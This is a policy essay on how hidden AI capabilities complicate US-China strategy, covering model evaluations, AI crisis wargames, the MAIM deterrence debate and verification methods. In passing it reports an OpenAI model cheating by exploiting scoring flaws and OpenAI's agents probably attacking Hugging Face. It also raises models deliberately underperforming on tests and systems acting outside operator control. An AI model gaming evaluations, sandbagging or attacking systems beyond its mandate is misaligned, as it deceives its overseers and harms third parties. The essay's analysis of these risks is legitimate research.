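The US government can test some American models before customers or foreign governments see them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often remove or weaken a model's safeguards for these tests, so that it will attempt dangerous tasks it would normally refuse.

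Even then the result may be unclear. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to earn the marks without doing the task. Such an attempt might count as a failure, but finding the flaw can take considerable skill.

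The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a 24-fold increase takes about a year and a half, roughly twice the lag that CAISI found between DeepSeek and the American frontier. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the larger figures mainly show that the test was too easy for the model.

A developer may also fail to notice what its own models are doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the models, the computers and the records of their activity, but it did not find until 20 July that its own agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible. A perfect count of OpenAI's chips would hardly have helped a foreign intelligence service find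 this out sooner.

Rival governments will usually have much less access than METR or OpenAI. Scher and Thiergart wrote that a government testing another country's model would also need to know that it had received the right model, and that the science of evaluation was still at an early stage.

### How invisible is an AI programme?

In 1958 American analysts had little evidence about Soviet missiles beyond a few launches from one test range, and Khrushchev had no reason to let them inspect a missile. AI developers, by contrast, sell the public access to their models, publish test results to attract customers, and sometimes put the complete model on the internet. Engineers in Washington can run DeepSeek V4, for example, on their own computers.

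There is a strong case that AI is more visible than Soviet missiles were in 1958, but it depends on companies releasing their models, and the newest model may not be on sale. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For several weeks before the announcement, people were using a version of it through Microsoft's Bing search engine, without official confirmation of what it was. Outsiders can therefore use a new generation of model without knowing it.

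Even a short delay in releasing models makes a small lag much more uncertain. Suppose the best released Chinese model is eight months behind the best released American one. If a Chinese developer is secretly using a model six months ahead of its public one, and the Americans are holding nothing back, the true lag is two months. If only the Americans are holding back a model six months ahead, the lag is fourteen months. If both are, the lag is still eight months. CAISI's agreements help Washington judge how far unreleased American models are ahead of public ones, but Washington has no similar access to unreleased Chinese models, nor does Beijing to American ones.

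Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, the US agencies judged that China aimed to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement concerns intent and doesn't estimate what unreleased Chinese models can do, whereas the secret missile estimates of the 1950s at least contained figures that officials could debate.

Outsiders can see some of a rival's AI programme, but a developer's newest model is largely invisible to them while it is deployed only internally. Companies usually want to keep that period short because they need sales to pay for their chips. But a government project would not need customers, and a company might also keep a model to itself if using it to build the next one were worth more than selling it.

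## 2023 to 2026: how AI crisis games handle an unseen rival

Designers of AI crisis games cannot look up what a rival's unreleased model can do, so they have to invent the model and decide how much to tell the players. Averch and Lavin's players in the 1960s had reliable figures for both sides' forces. Players in the AI exercises usually have less information, and in some exercises the rival's model may have no fixed capabilities.

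### Secret research in Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, governments and companies race to build "radically transformative AI", which the game's designers define as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge turned it from a free-form exercise into a structured game in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games that three of the designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

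Usually two teams play governments and two play companies. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions, which can be almost anything its government or company might do. It also divides its research effort among the advances on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI developments depend on which others. Every team commits to its choices before learning what the others chose. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret, in which case the facilitator, who does the job of Control, works out the results privately.

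The facilitator therefore knows the true state of every programme, but each team knows only its own and may be lied to about the others. For example, the Chinese team might announce a turn of safety research but secretly move up a level in language models. The American team, which hears only the announcement, can use one of its two policy actions to spy, and the facilitator decides whether the spying succeeds. Because the tree was drawn up in advance, no team can secretly develop anything its designers had not thought of, a limit that SAFE also had in 1962.

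According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Deception was also common, even after teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. Theft would help to explain this, since a thief catches up with the victim at once. Dividing the games into turns may also have contributed, because the record doesn't show a lead of a few months if both teams finish in the same turn.

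Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes losing governments as doing this "sometimes". It is hard to choose between "often" and "sometimes" because the finding comes from grouping the facilitators' recollections, not from counting the outcomes of each game. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

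They also acknowledged that they had helped design the game, ruled on the players' free-form actions and written the paper. A facilitator who thinks models are easy to steal will let more thefts succeed, and players will notice that theft works. The players also differed from typical officials. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI.

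### Two Moonshots

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter, and the players normally act as senior policymakers in one government. Rich Girven of the RAND team counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants work out what the crisis means for the United States, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a course of action to the president.

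In the first turn, the US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In Girven's shorter account, China announces the programme. Players could suspect that an announcement was a boast, like Khrushchev's in 1959, whereas their trust in a report of a secret decision would depend on the agencies' sources.

Either way, players learn China's intent, budget and deadline, but not what its models can do. They have to judge for themselves whether anyone could reach AGI in a year. Outside the game, analysts could look for signs of some of the spending in satellite images. Huawei's site at Horinger took 14 months to go from one working building to three, so a 12-month programme would have to rely heavily on chips and buildings that China already had.

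The second turn moves to the United States. A leading American AI company tells the government that its system has crossed a performance threshold, says this is AGI, and asks for direct support. The company obviously benefits if the government believes it. Participants again had to judge whether a technical claim was true, although a real government could at least ask the company for access to the model. Based on Predd and colleagues' description, the organizers could have run both turns without deciding how close China really was.

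The participants disagreed about what to do, and Predd and colleagues trace the disagreement to a few beliefs. One was about first-mover advantage, or what the first country to reach AGI would gain over the second. The more participants believed in a large advantage, the more seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

Two advisers who agree about China's progress and the risk of war can still give opposite advice about sabotage if they disagree about whether China's lead would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage would cut the chance of China reaching AGI first from 50 to 30 per cent but raise the chance of war from 1 to 5 per cent. If war would do the United States 100 units of harm, sabotage adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm from war. If being second would do only 10 units of harm, because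 the Americans would soon catch up, sabotage prevents 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. If being second would do 50 units of harm, because the lead would last, sabotage prevents 10.

Participants also disagreed about how dangerous AI itself was. Those who thought it less serious than falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

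The third belief was about how much time was left, and it depended partly on what participants meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because officials use them to check facts, so a president who accepted this advice would have less opportunity to find out whether the Chinese deadline was realistic.

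Less contentiously, participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulation to help American companies. They saw opportunities to give developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage.

All six runs used the same scenario, so the differences in advice came from what people already believed about AI and China. This suggests that a better intelligence report may not settle such an argument. The runs do not show how the advice would have changed if the report had given China five years. It is also unclear whether the beliefs came first, because someone who already favoured confrontation might use a first-mover advantage to justify it.

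### A cyber system that appears suddenly

In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, the rival's AI is already working when the players hear of it. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the exercise, describes six sessions in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's national security cabinet.

The players learn that China has a system called LING MAO, which automates software engineering, including finding and fixing weaknesses in code. As it comes into use, the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove it is responsible. LING MAO might be acting outside its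 operators' control, or somebody else might be exploiting the confusion.

According to the newsletter, many participants argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. For example, if American agencies had ten ways into Chinese networks and China closed three a day, only one would remain after three days. A three-day investigation might establish who was behind the attacks, but by then the United States would have lost most of the access it could use to respond.

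LING MAO's first visible effect was defensive, since China was repairing its own software. Players still had good reason to worry, because such a system could probably attack as well. The scenario then added large attacks on the American economy, and the newsletter does not separate what players wanted before the attacks from what they wanted afterwards. The attacks may have contributed more to the players' aggressiveness than the hidden system did.

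The players also lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO's capabilities and about how far comparable American models had progressed. A cabinet that does not know what its own country's companies have built cannot tell whether the country is behind, even with good intelligence on its rival.

In other RAND games the main unknown is who is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger over AI and leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond. The attacker's identity is also unclear at first in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues. In these games the government needs better evidence about an event that has already happened, whereas the cabinet in Two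 Moonshots needed to know about something China had not yet built.

RAND has also built a game about attacking a rival's AI programme. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, Breakwater, which RAND uses to study when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other side down, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks that players will take. RAND describes what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. How the game treats secrecy will matter a great deal, because it determines whether players who attack are acting on a known gap or a guess.

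### Ambiguous reports, a machine opponent and players who are AIs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a single workshop in Washington on 8 April 2025. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Some participants played the CIA or the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's.

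In Two Moonshots, players had to assess one report of a Chinese programme. In this exercise, players had to consider a Chinese breakthrough, an accident and foreign meddling, each of which might explain some of the evidence. They argued about how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute's account does not list the players' decisions, so the exercise is better evidence that these questions are difficult than of how officials would answer them.

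*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government. An AI agent, also named Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game is set in the summer of 2027. China has in effect quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need.

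Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days, and then added attacks on commercial logistics companies. In the third move it attacked AI logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, trying to corrupt the data they used to make decisions.

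CSIS was impressed by how the agent adapted, but the agent had the advantage of choosing after the Americans. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and the Americans put five on each of six targets and none on the other four. An agent with this information can win the four empty targets with 12 tokens and two of the defended ones with another 16. If it had to choose without it and put three tokens on every target, it would win only the four empty ones.

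The Americans were unsure where China would attack, a more familiar problem than not knowing whether it had a secret AI model. Defense One (2026) reported that the organisers asked journalists to leave so that participants could speak more candidly, so CSIS is the main source for what happened. CSIS concluded that a trained agent could imitate Beijing effectively. The agent's choices resembled past Chinese operations, but CSIS had trained it on those operations, and nobody could compare its choices with what Chinese leaders would have done in the same crisis.

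The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a tabletop game in which some participants play the AI systems. A government may know exactly how capable its own model is without knowing the model's goals. The game starts about nine months before AI far surpasses people, and some players have concluded that this leaves China too little time to change its position. In one game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute.

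In a game at the Hoover Institution, participants had to decide how to use their own new AI tool during a crisis over Taiwan. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas date the game from August 2023 to November 2024 in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. Like the cyber-nuclear experiment, it gave players a new capability of their own to worry about, rather than an unseen rival's.

### Few runs and mostly no comparison group

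Six runs is a very small sample. Even if all six Cyber Surprise teams had recommended sabotage, which the newsletter does not claim, the true share of teams that would recommend it could be as low as about 61 per cent, because at that share six out of six would still happen about one time in twenty. This estimate applies only to the kind of people RAND invites.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines 26 games, including some of Cyber Surprise. The larger number makes recurring problems easier to find. But the five scenarios differ in many ways besides what players know about a rival, so the pooled results cannot isolate the effect of that missing information.

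More runs of the same scenario would not show whether uncertainty about a rival's capability leads teams to choose sabotage. If nine teams in ten chose it when they could not see that capability, perhaps nine in ten would also choose it when they could. Schneider's cyber-nuclear experiment allowed a comparison because some groups had an exploit and others did not. The AI exercises mostly give every team the same kind of uncertainty.

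The scenarios also tend to start from a breakthrough, or at least from a serious attempt at one. Umpires in the 1950s excluded implausible events, but in RAND's AI exercises a participant who thinks nobody can build AGI in a year still has to spend two hours advising the president about it. Girven defends this by saying that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". This is reasonable, because preparing for an event can be useful even if it never happens. But exercises with that aim can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden Chinese lead is, or how often a real president would choose the most aggressive option on the list.

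Players in both Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise wanted better information about AI capabilities at home and abroad. But the organisers had written both scenarios around missing information, so some players were likely to ask for it. Otherwise, I would be slower to dismiss this result than the others.

### The same crisis with four different estimates

An article in War on the Rocks describes analytic wargames as games built like experiments, in which researchers control the variables and run the game often enough to test a specific hypothesis. Designers could study hidden capability this way with a fairly simple game.

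Control would first decide how far along the Chinese project really is, for example 12 months from finishing an AI system able to break into most American government networks. Every Blue team would receive the same briefing except for one sentence. One group of teams would read the accurate estimate of 12 months. A second would read that the system is 3 months away, which overstates China's progress, and a third that it is 36 months away, which understates it. The fourth would read that the project exists but that the agencies cannot estimate when it will finish. Control would play China from a script so that every team faced the same opponent.

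Before any discussion, each player would privately write down when the system was likely to be ready. These answers would show whether the briefing had changed anyone's mind, and what players who weren't given an estimate had assumed. Teams would then choose from a fixed list of actions, ranging from waiting to sabotage and military attack. In the second round, they could give up one action to get better intelligence. In the third, Control would reveal the true date and let them revise their plans.

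If teams with the inflated estimate attacked more often than teams with the accurate one, the overestimate would be the likely cause. If teams with no estimate behaved like those with the inflated one, players probably assume the worst when they have no figure. If all four groups behaved alike, players' existing beliefs about AI, like those in Two Moonshots, may matter more than the estimate.

The rival's progress is hidden in all four groups, because even the players with the accurate figure cannot confirm it. A fifth group could receive the same 12-month figure with Control's guarantee that it is true. Comparing this group with the one given the accurate figure without a guarantee would isolate the effect of being unable to confirm a correct figure.

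Suppose that 20 per cent of teams choose sabotage or attack with the accurate estimate and 50 per cent do so with the inflated one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the organisers would need about 39 teams in each group:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 39.

Four groups would need 156 teams of five, or 780 people. If each person played for two hours, the total would be 1,560 player hours, slightly more than the 1,400 that Girven counted at RAND. The fifth group would raise the number of people to 975. Organisers would struggle to recruit that many former officials, but they could start with students and then check whether a smaller group of officials behaved similarly.

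The table compares the exercises with this test. It omits Breakwater because RAND's summary gives neither the rules nor the players' choices.

| Exercise | Who knows the truth about the rival | What players learn | Can it be false? | Can players get better information? | What players did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising | The facilitator | What rivals disclose and spies discover | Yes; deception was common | Yes, by spying | Stole models and secrets; losing blocs often used force |
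| Two Moonshots | Perhaps nobody | A reported 12-month Chinese programme, then an American firm's claim of AGI | Players had to judge both claims | No method described; players wanted one | Divided over speeding up, countering China or seeking an understanding |
| Cyber Surprise | At most the organisers | LING MAO exists; its full abilities and the attacker are unclear | The evidence against Beijing might mislead | Some suggested stealing the model | Many favoured sabotage or using access before losing it |
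| Institute for Security and Technology | At most the organisers | Ambiguous signs of an accident, foreign interference and Chinese AGI | Yes | Not described | Debated verification and proportionate responses |
| Red Kraken | The AI agent knows its own plan | Warning of cyberattacks, then the results of each move | Not described | Not described | Spread their defences while the agent attacked the gaps |
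| AI Futures game | Participants playing the AIs know the AIs' goals | What other players say and do | Yes | Not described | In one game, missile strikes destroyed data centres |
| Proposed test | Control | One of four briefings | Yes, in two groups | Yes, by giving up an action | Not yet run |

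## 2025 and 2026: deterrence, preventive attack and verification when progress is hidden

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. They defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

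A government can threaten nuclear retaliation without knowing much about the enemy's research, but it can't threaten an AI project with sabotage unless it knows which project to attack and when.

### What MAIM requires a government to know

According to the argument for MAIM, superintelligence might let a single state invent new weapons so quickly that even its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. The rivals would not trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would hold back. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) identified the activity most worth deterring as an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors.

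The saboteur needs to know where the project is, whether its staff have handed the research over to AI systems, and how much time is left. Afterwards it needs to know whether the attack worked, since a copy of the model may survive elsewhere. Satellite pictures can show where a large data centre is but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside.

### Arnold's objection and the reply

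Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thought governments would make mistakes in both directions. He set out his reasons in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own proposal.)

Arnold's first reason was that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm may matter as much and is harder to see. The general point is sound, but his example is not a very good one. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had published the underlying model and a paper on it the month before.

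Hendrycks and Khoja replied that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. This answers the fear that a rival could build superintelligence in a basement. It doesn't help with another of Arnold's cases, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington counts them correctly but mistakes the stockpile for a rush to build superintelligence.

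Arnold also thought a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections range from months to years. If an intelligence agency needs two months to notice a recursion and another to convince the president, three months remain to act in a six-month recursion, but a three-week recursion would end before the agency noticed it. Nobody has observed a recursion, so projections are the only guide to how long one would take. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, even though it had all the records, so a foreign government would have little chance of detecting the fastest recursion in time to respond.

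Spying might fill some of the gaps. Arnold thought Chinese companies were harder to infiltrate than American ones, whose security he called "shockingly lax". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that security is poor at most labs and give this as one reason sabotage is feasible. But if Beijing can learn much more about American labs than Washington can about Chinese ones, Washington will have to guess more often. As Arnold pointed out, a spy who can watch a project can probably also steal from it, so companies have good commercial reasons to improve their security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a rival may have trouble distinguishing that from a company trying to prevent theft.

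Their broadest reply was that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. I think they are right, since governments can think of sabotage on their own. But the reply does not settle whether adopting MAIM would reduce the danger. Plans for sabotage make a false alarm more dangerous, while the inspections and agreed limits that MAIM also recommends would make false alarms rarer. The sabotage plans are likely to come first, because a government can prepare them alone but needs its rival's consent for inspections.

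Several critics also complained that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed the recursion as one, and added that deterrence can work with a vague threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test them. But an attack that takes down a power grid is obvious, even if Washington's response is uncertain, while a rival may not know that a recursion has happened. Developers will probably also hand over their research to AI gradually, so even an insider would be unsure when it became fully autonomous.

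### Would the threat deter anyone?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, and his colleague Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that recursive AI self-improvement could turn a short lead into an enormous one.

This depends on how much a recursion speeds up research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its recursion begins. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made 60 months of progress at the old speed if research goes ten times faster, or 12 months if it goes only twice as fast. A rival that steals the model loses much less ground in either case. Wildeford and Delaney have good evidence about the present gap, but it can't settle what would happen after a recursion, which has not yet occurred.

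Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to threaten a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that spies and military hackers would prepare anyway, because that is their job. They are probably right about the preparations, but a political leader has to order the attack, and the rival has to believe that the leader would. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a policy of winning the race, and a Chinese official would not learn from it what Washington might do if it were losing.

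Wildeford and Delaney also objected that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence, and that the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't require reliable retaliation or a known saboteur, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds and can stop it anonymously.

They are right that anonymous sabotage can destroy a project. But they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival recognises the warning and knows who sent it. Large training runs break down constantly, so engineers might blame the sabotage on a faulty cable and miss the warning.

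Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised what seems to me the most serious difficulty. A state loses its project whether it stops under threat or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods, so that a state that avoids a recursion can keep a slower programme.

An example with invented values shows the limits of this answer. Suppose a state values a tolerated, slower programme at 50, a decisive lead at 100 and a sabotaged programme at 0. If sabotage stops a racing state with probability s, racing is worth 100 × (1 − s), and the state holds back only if s is above one-half. If the rival detects the race 60 per cent of the time and its sabotage works in 70 per cent of those cases, s is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, racing is worth 58, and the threat fails. If detection rises to 80 per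 cent, s is 0.56, racing is worth 44, and the state holds back. Whether MAIM deters a state therefore depends partly on the kind of observation that Arnold thought unreliable.

### What one warning is worth

In 1,000 hypothetical situations, a government wonders whether its rival is close to a decisive capability. The rival is close in 100 of them. A warning sign, such as a sudden purchase of chips, appears in 80 of those 100 situations and in 180 of the other 900.

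| | Warning | No warning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival is close | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rival is not close | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Chance that the rival is close | 80/260 = 31% | 20/740 = 2.7% | 10% |

More than two-thirds of the warnings are false alarms, even though the sign is four times as common when the rival is close, because harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one. A second warning of the same quality would raise the probability of a dangerous case to 64 per cent if it were independent of the first, but not if both traced back to the same informant.

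The starting figure of 10 per cent matters just as much, and nobody has a good way to measure it. An analyst who starts at 2 per cent reaches about 8 per cent after one warning, and one who starts at 40 per cent reaches 73 per cent. Officials can therefore read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It would usually be called a preventive attack, because it stops a rival from becoming stronger later rather than forestalling an attack already under way. They also argue that seeking total dominance through AI is itself an aggressive act, whereas Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about dominance, the attacker has to know that its rival is seeking it, and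 after one warning there is a 31 per cent chance that the rival is.

A government may attack on those odds anyway. Suppose that an attack would always stop the rival but would bring retaliation that did the attacker 30 units of harm. If losing the race would do 60 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting after a warning is 0.31 × 60, or about 19, and the government waits. If losing would do 200 units, the expected harm is about 62 and the government attacks, though 69 per cent of such attacks would hit a rival that was not close. At 1,200 units, even the 2.7 per cent chance that remains without a warning makes the expected harm about 32, so the government attacks with or without a warning. Arnold expected something like this, because a state may fear permanent domination more than retaliation. He added that each side would know the other was reasoning this way, which would give it another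 reason to attack first.

The table's other column shows the opposite error, a missed danger. In 20 of the 100 dangerous cases, no sign appears and the government does nothing, as the US government did in September 1962 when its agencies judged Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely. A stricter standard of evidence would cause more misses. If analysts waited for a sign that appears in 50 per cent of dangerous cases and only 5 per cent of harmless ones, false alarms would fall from 180 to 45, but misses would rise from 20 to 50.

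Concealment means the government learns less from both a warning and the absence of one. If a rival close to success hides half of its warning signs, they appear in only 40 per cent of dangerous cases. The chance that the rival is close is then 18 per cent after a warning and nearly 8 per cent without one.

### Other ways to respond

| Response | If the rival is close | If the rival is not close |
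| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | May stop or delay it | Starts a conflict for nothing |
| Racing on worst-case assumptions | May keep up | Gives the rival a reason to race |
| Resilience | Limits the damage | Costs money, but much of the work is useful anyway |
| Deliberate disclosure | May deter the rival, or show it what to copy | May calm it, if it believes what it sees |
| Agreed verification | May give earlier warning | Reduces false alarms, at some cost in secrets |

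Racing is tempting because neither side has to decide what the other is doing, and it can lead both to keep expanding their programmes even if neither lies or attacks. If each side can see most of the other's programme, assumes that half as much again is hidden, and builds to match the total, a programme of 100 units leads the rival to build 150. The first side then builds 225, and the rival about 338. Developers who are racing also have less time to test their own models.

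RAND's Rideout strategy (2026) relies on resilience, meaning that a country prepares to withstand a rival's advantage so that it does not have to prevent it. Repairing software and keeping backup ways to run a power grid or command a missile force also protect against criminals and accidents, so a government can begin without knowing how advanced its rival is. Resilience also makes false alarms less dangerous. In the example of the 30-unit attack, if resilience cuts the harm of losing from 200 units to 60, the probability needed to justify attacking rises from 15 to 50 per cent, and a single warning is no longer enough to reach that threshold.

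The main difficulty is that states can't prepare specifically for weapons nobody has imagined, and superintelligence is supposed to produce such weapons. A rival may also see the preparations as a threat. In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, the first visible sign of the Chinese system that alarmed the American players was that it repaired Chinese software.

Disclosure suits a government that is ahead, because it can prove that it has a strong model by letting foreigners test it. Proving that it has nothing dangerous is harder, because a rival can always suspect that there is a better model in another building. Arnold expected states to spread false information to look less advanced, which would give rivals a reason to discount even honest reassurance. A rival can also learn from a demonstration what to fix, as with any secret weapon.

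### What verification could establish

Hendrycks and Khoja see verification as the later, more stable form of MAIM. They expect fear of sabotage to make states accept inspections, and they describe the technical work so far as "early yet promising". Arnold objected that the AI-assisted tools proposed for verification did not yet exist. Several methods are under discussion, some much closer to use than others.

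**Chip accounting** could establish how many chips a country has declared and whether they are where it says they are. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 1 per cent of 100,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. But a sample from the register cannot find chips that were never on it. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

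Some chips could report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. The main weakness is that if someone extracts the key, a small device near the server can answer while the chip works elsewhere.

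Sampling and serial numbers require permission but little new technology. Location checks need keys that a government can't extract even when it has the chip, and designers can't yet guarantee that. Either method would reveal how much spare capacity a developer has. A rival that has threatened sabotage could also use an accurate list of chip locations to choose targets.

Inspectors could establish what the declared chips are doing. They might measure electricity use and the traffic between machines, which usually differ between training a model and answering customers' questions. For a closer check, the developer would save the model at regular intervals during training and give the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each saved version. The inspectors would rerun one randomly chosen interval on a computer both sides trusted and check whether the result matched the fingerprint from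 the end of that interval.

A match would show that the developer had trained the model as declared, but would not rule out other models. The rerun needs the developer's code, training data and a saved version of the model, which are about the most valuable things it owns. The computer would have to keep these from the inspectors, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the developer had not rigged it. Nobody has built a computer that Washington and Beijing would both trust for this. Chips also round their calculations slightly differently from run to run, so the inspectors would need to agree on how close a match must be, and a developer could use that margin to hide some cheating.

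**Protected model tests** deal most directly with capability. The developer would load its model into a sealed computer, the other government would load its test questions, and only the score would come out. Neither side would see the other's material. The test questions might otherwise reveal what the testers knew about weapons or which weaknesses they had found in foreign software.

A high score would show that the model can do the tasks, but a low score could mean that the model is weak, that it deliberately performed poorly, or that the developer submitted an older version. To reduce the last risk, the testers would need access to the developer's data centre so they could compare the submitted model's fingerprint with that of the model running there. The sealed computer requires the same mutual trust as the one for rerunning training. Even with good access, a score can be hard to interpret,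 as METR found when an OpenAI model cheated on its tasks.

Chip accounting is the closest of these methods to being ready, but it provides the least information about capability. The SALT negotiators accepted a similar limitation when they counted launchers. AI negotiators would have more reason to worry about it, because a better training method can make the same chips several times as productive within a year or two.

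### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than any of this. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

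On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange will take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one.

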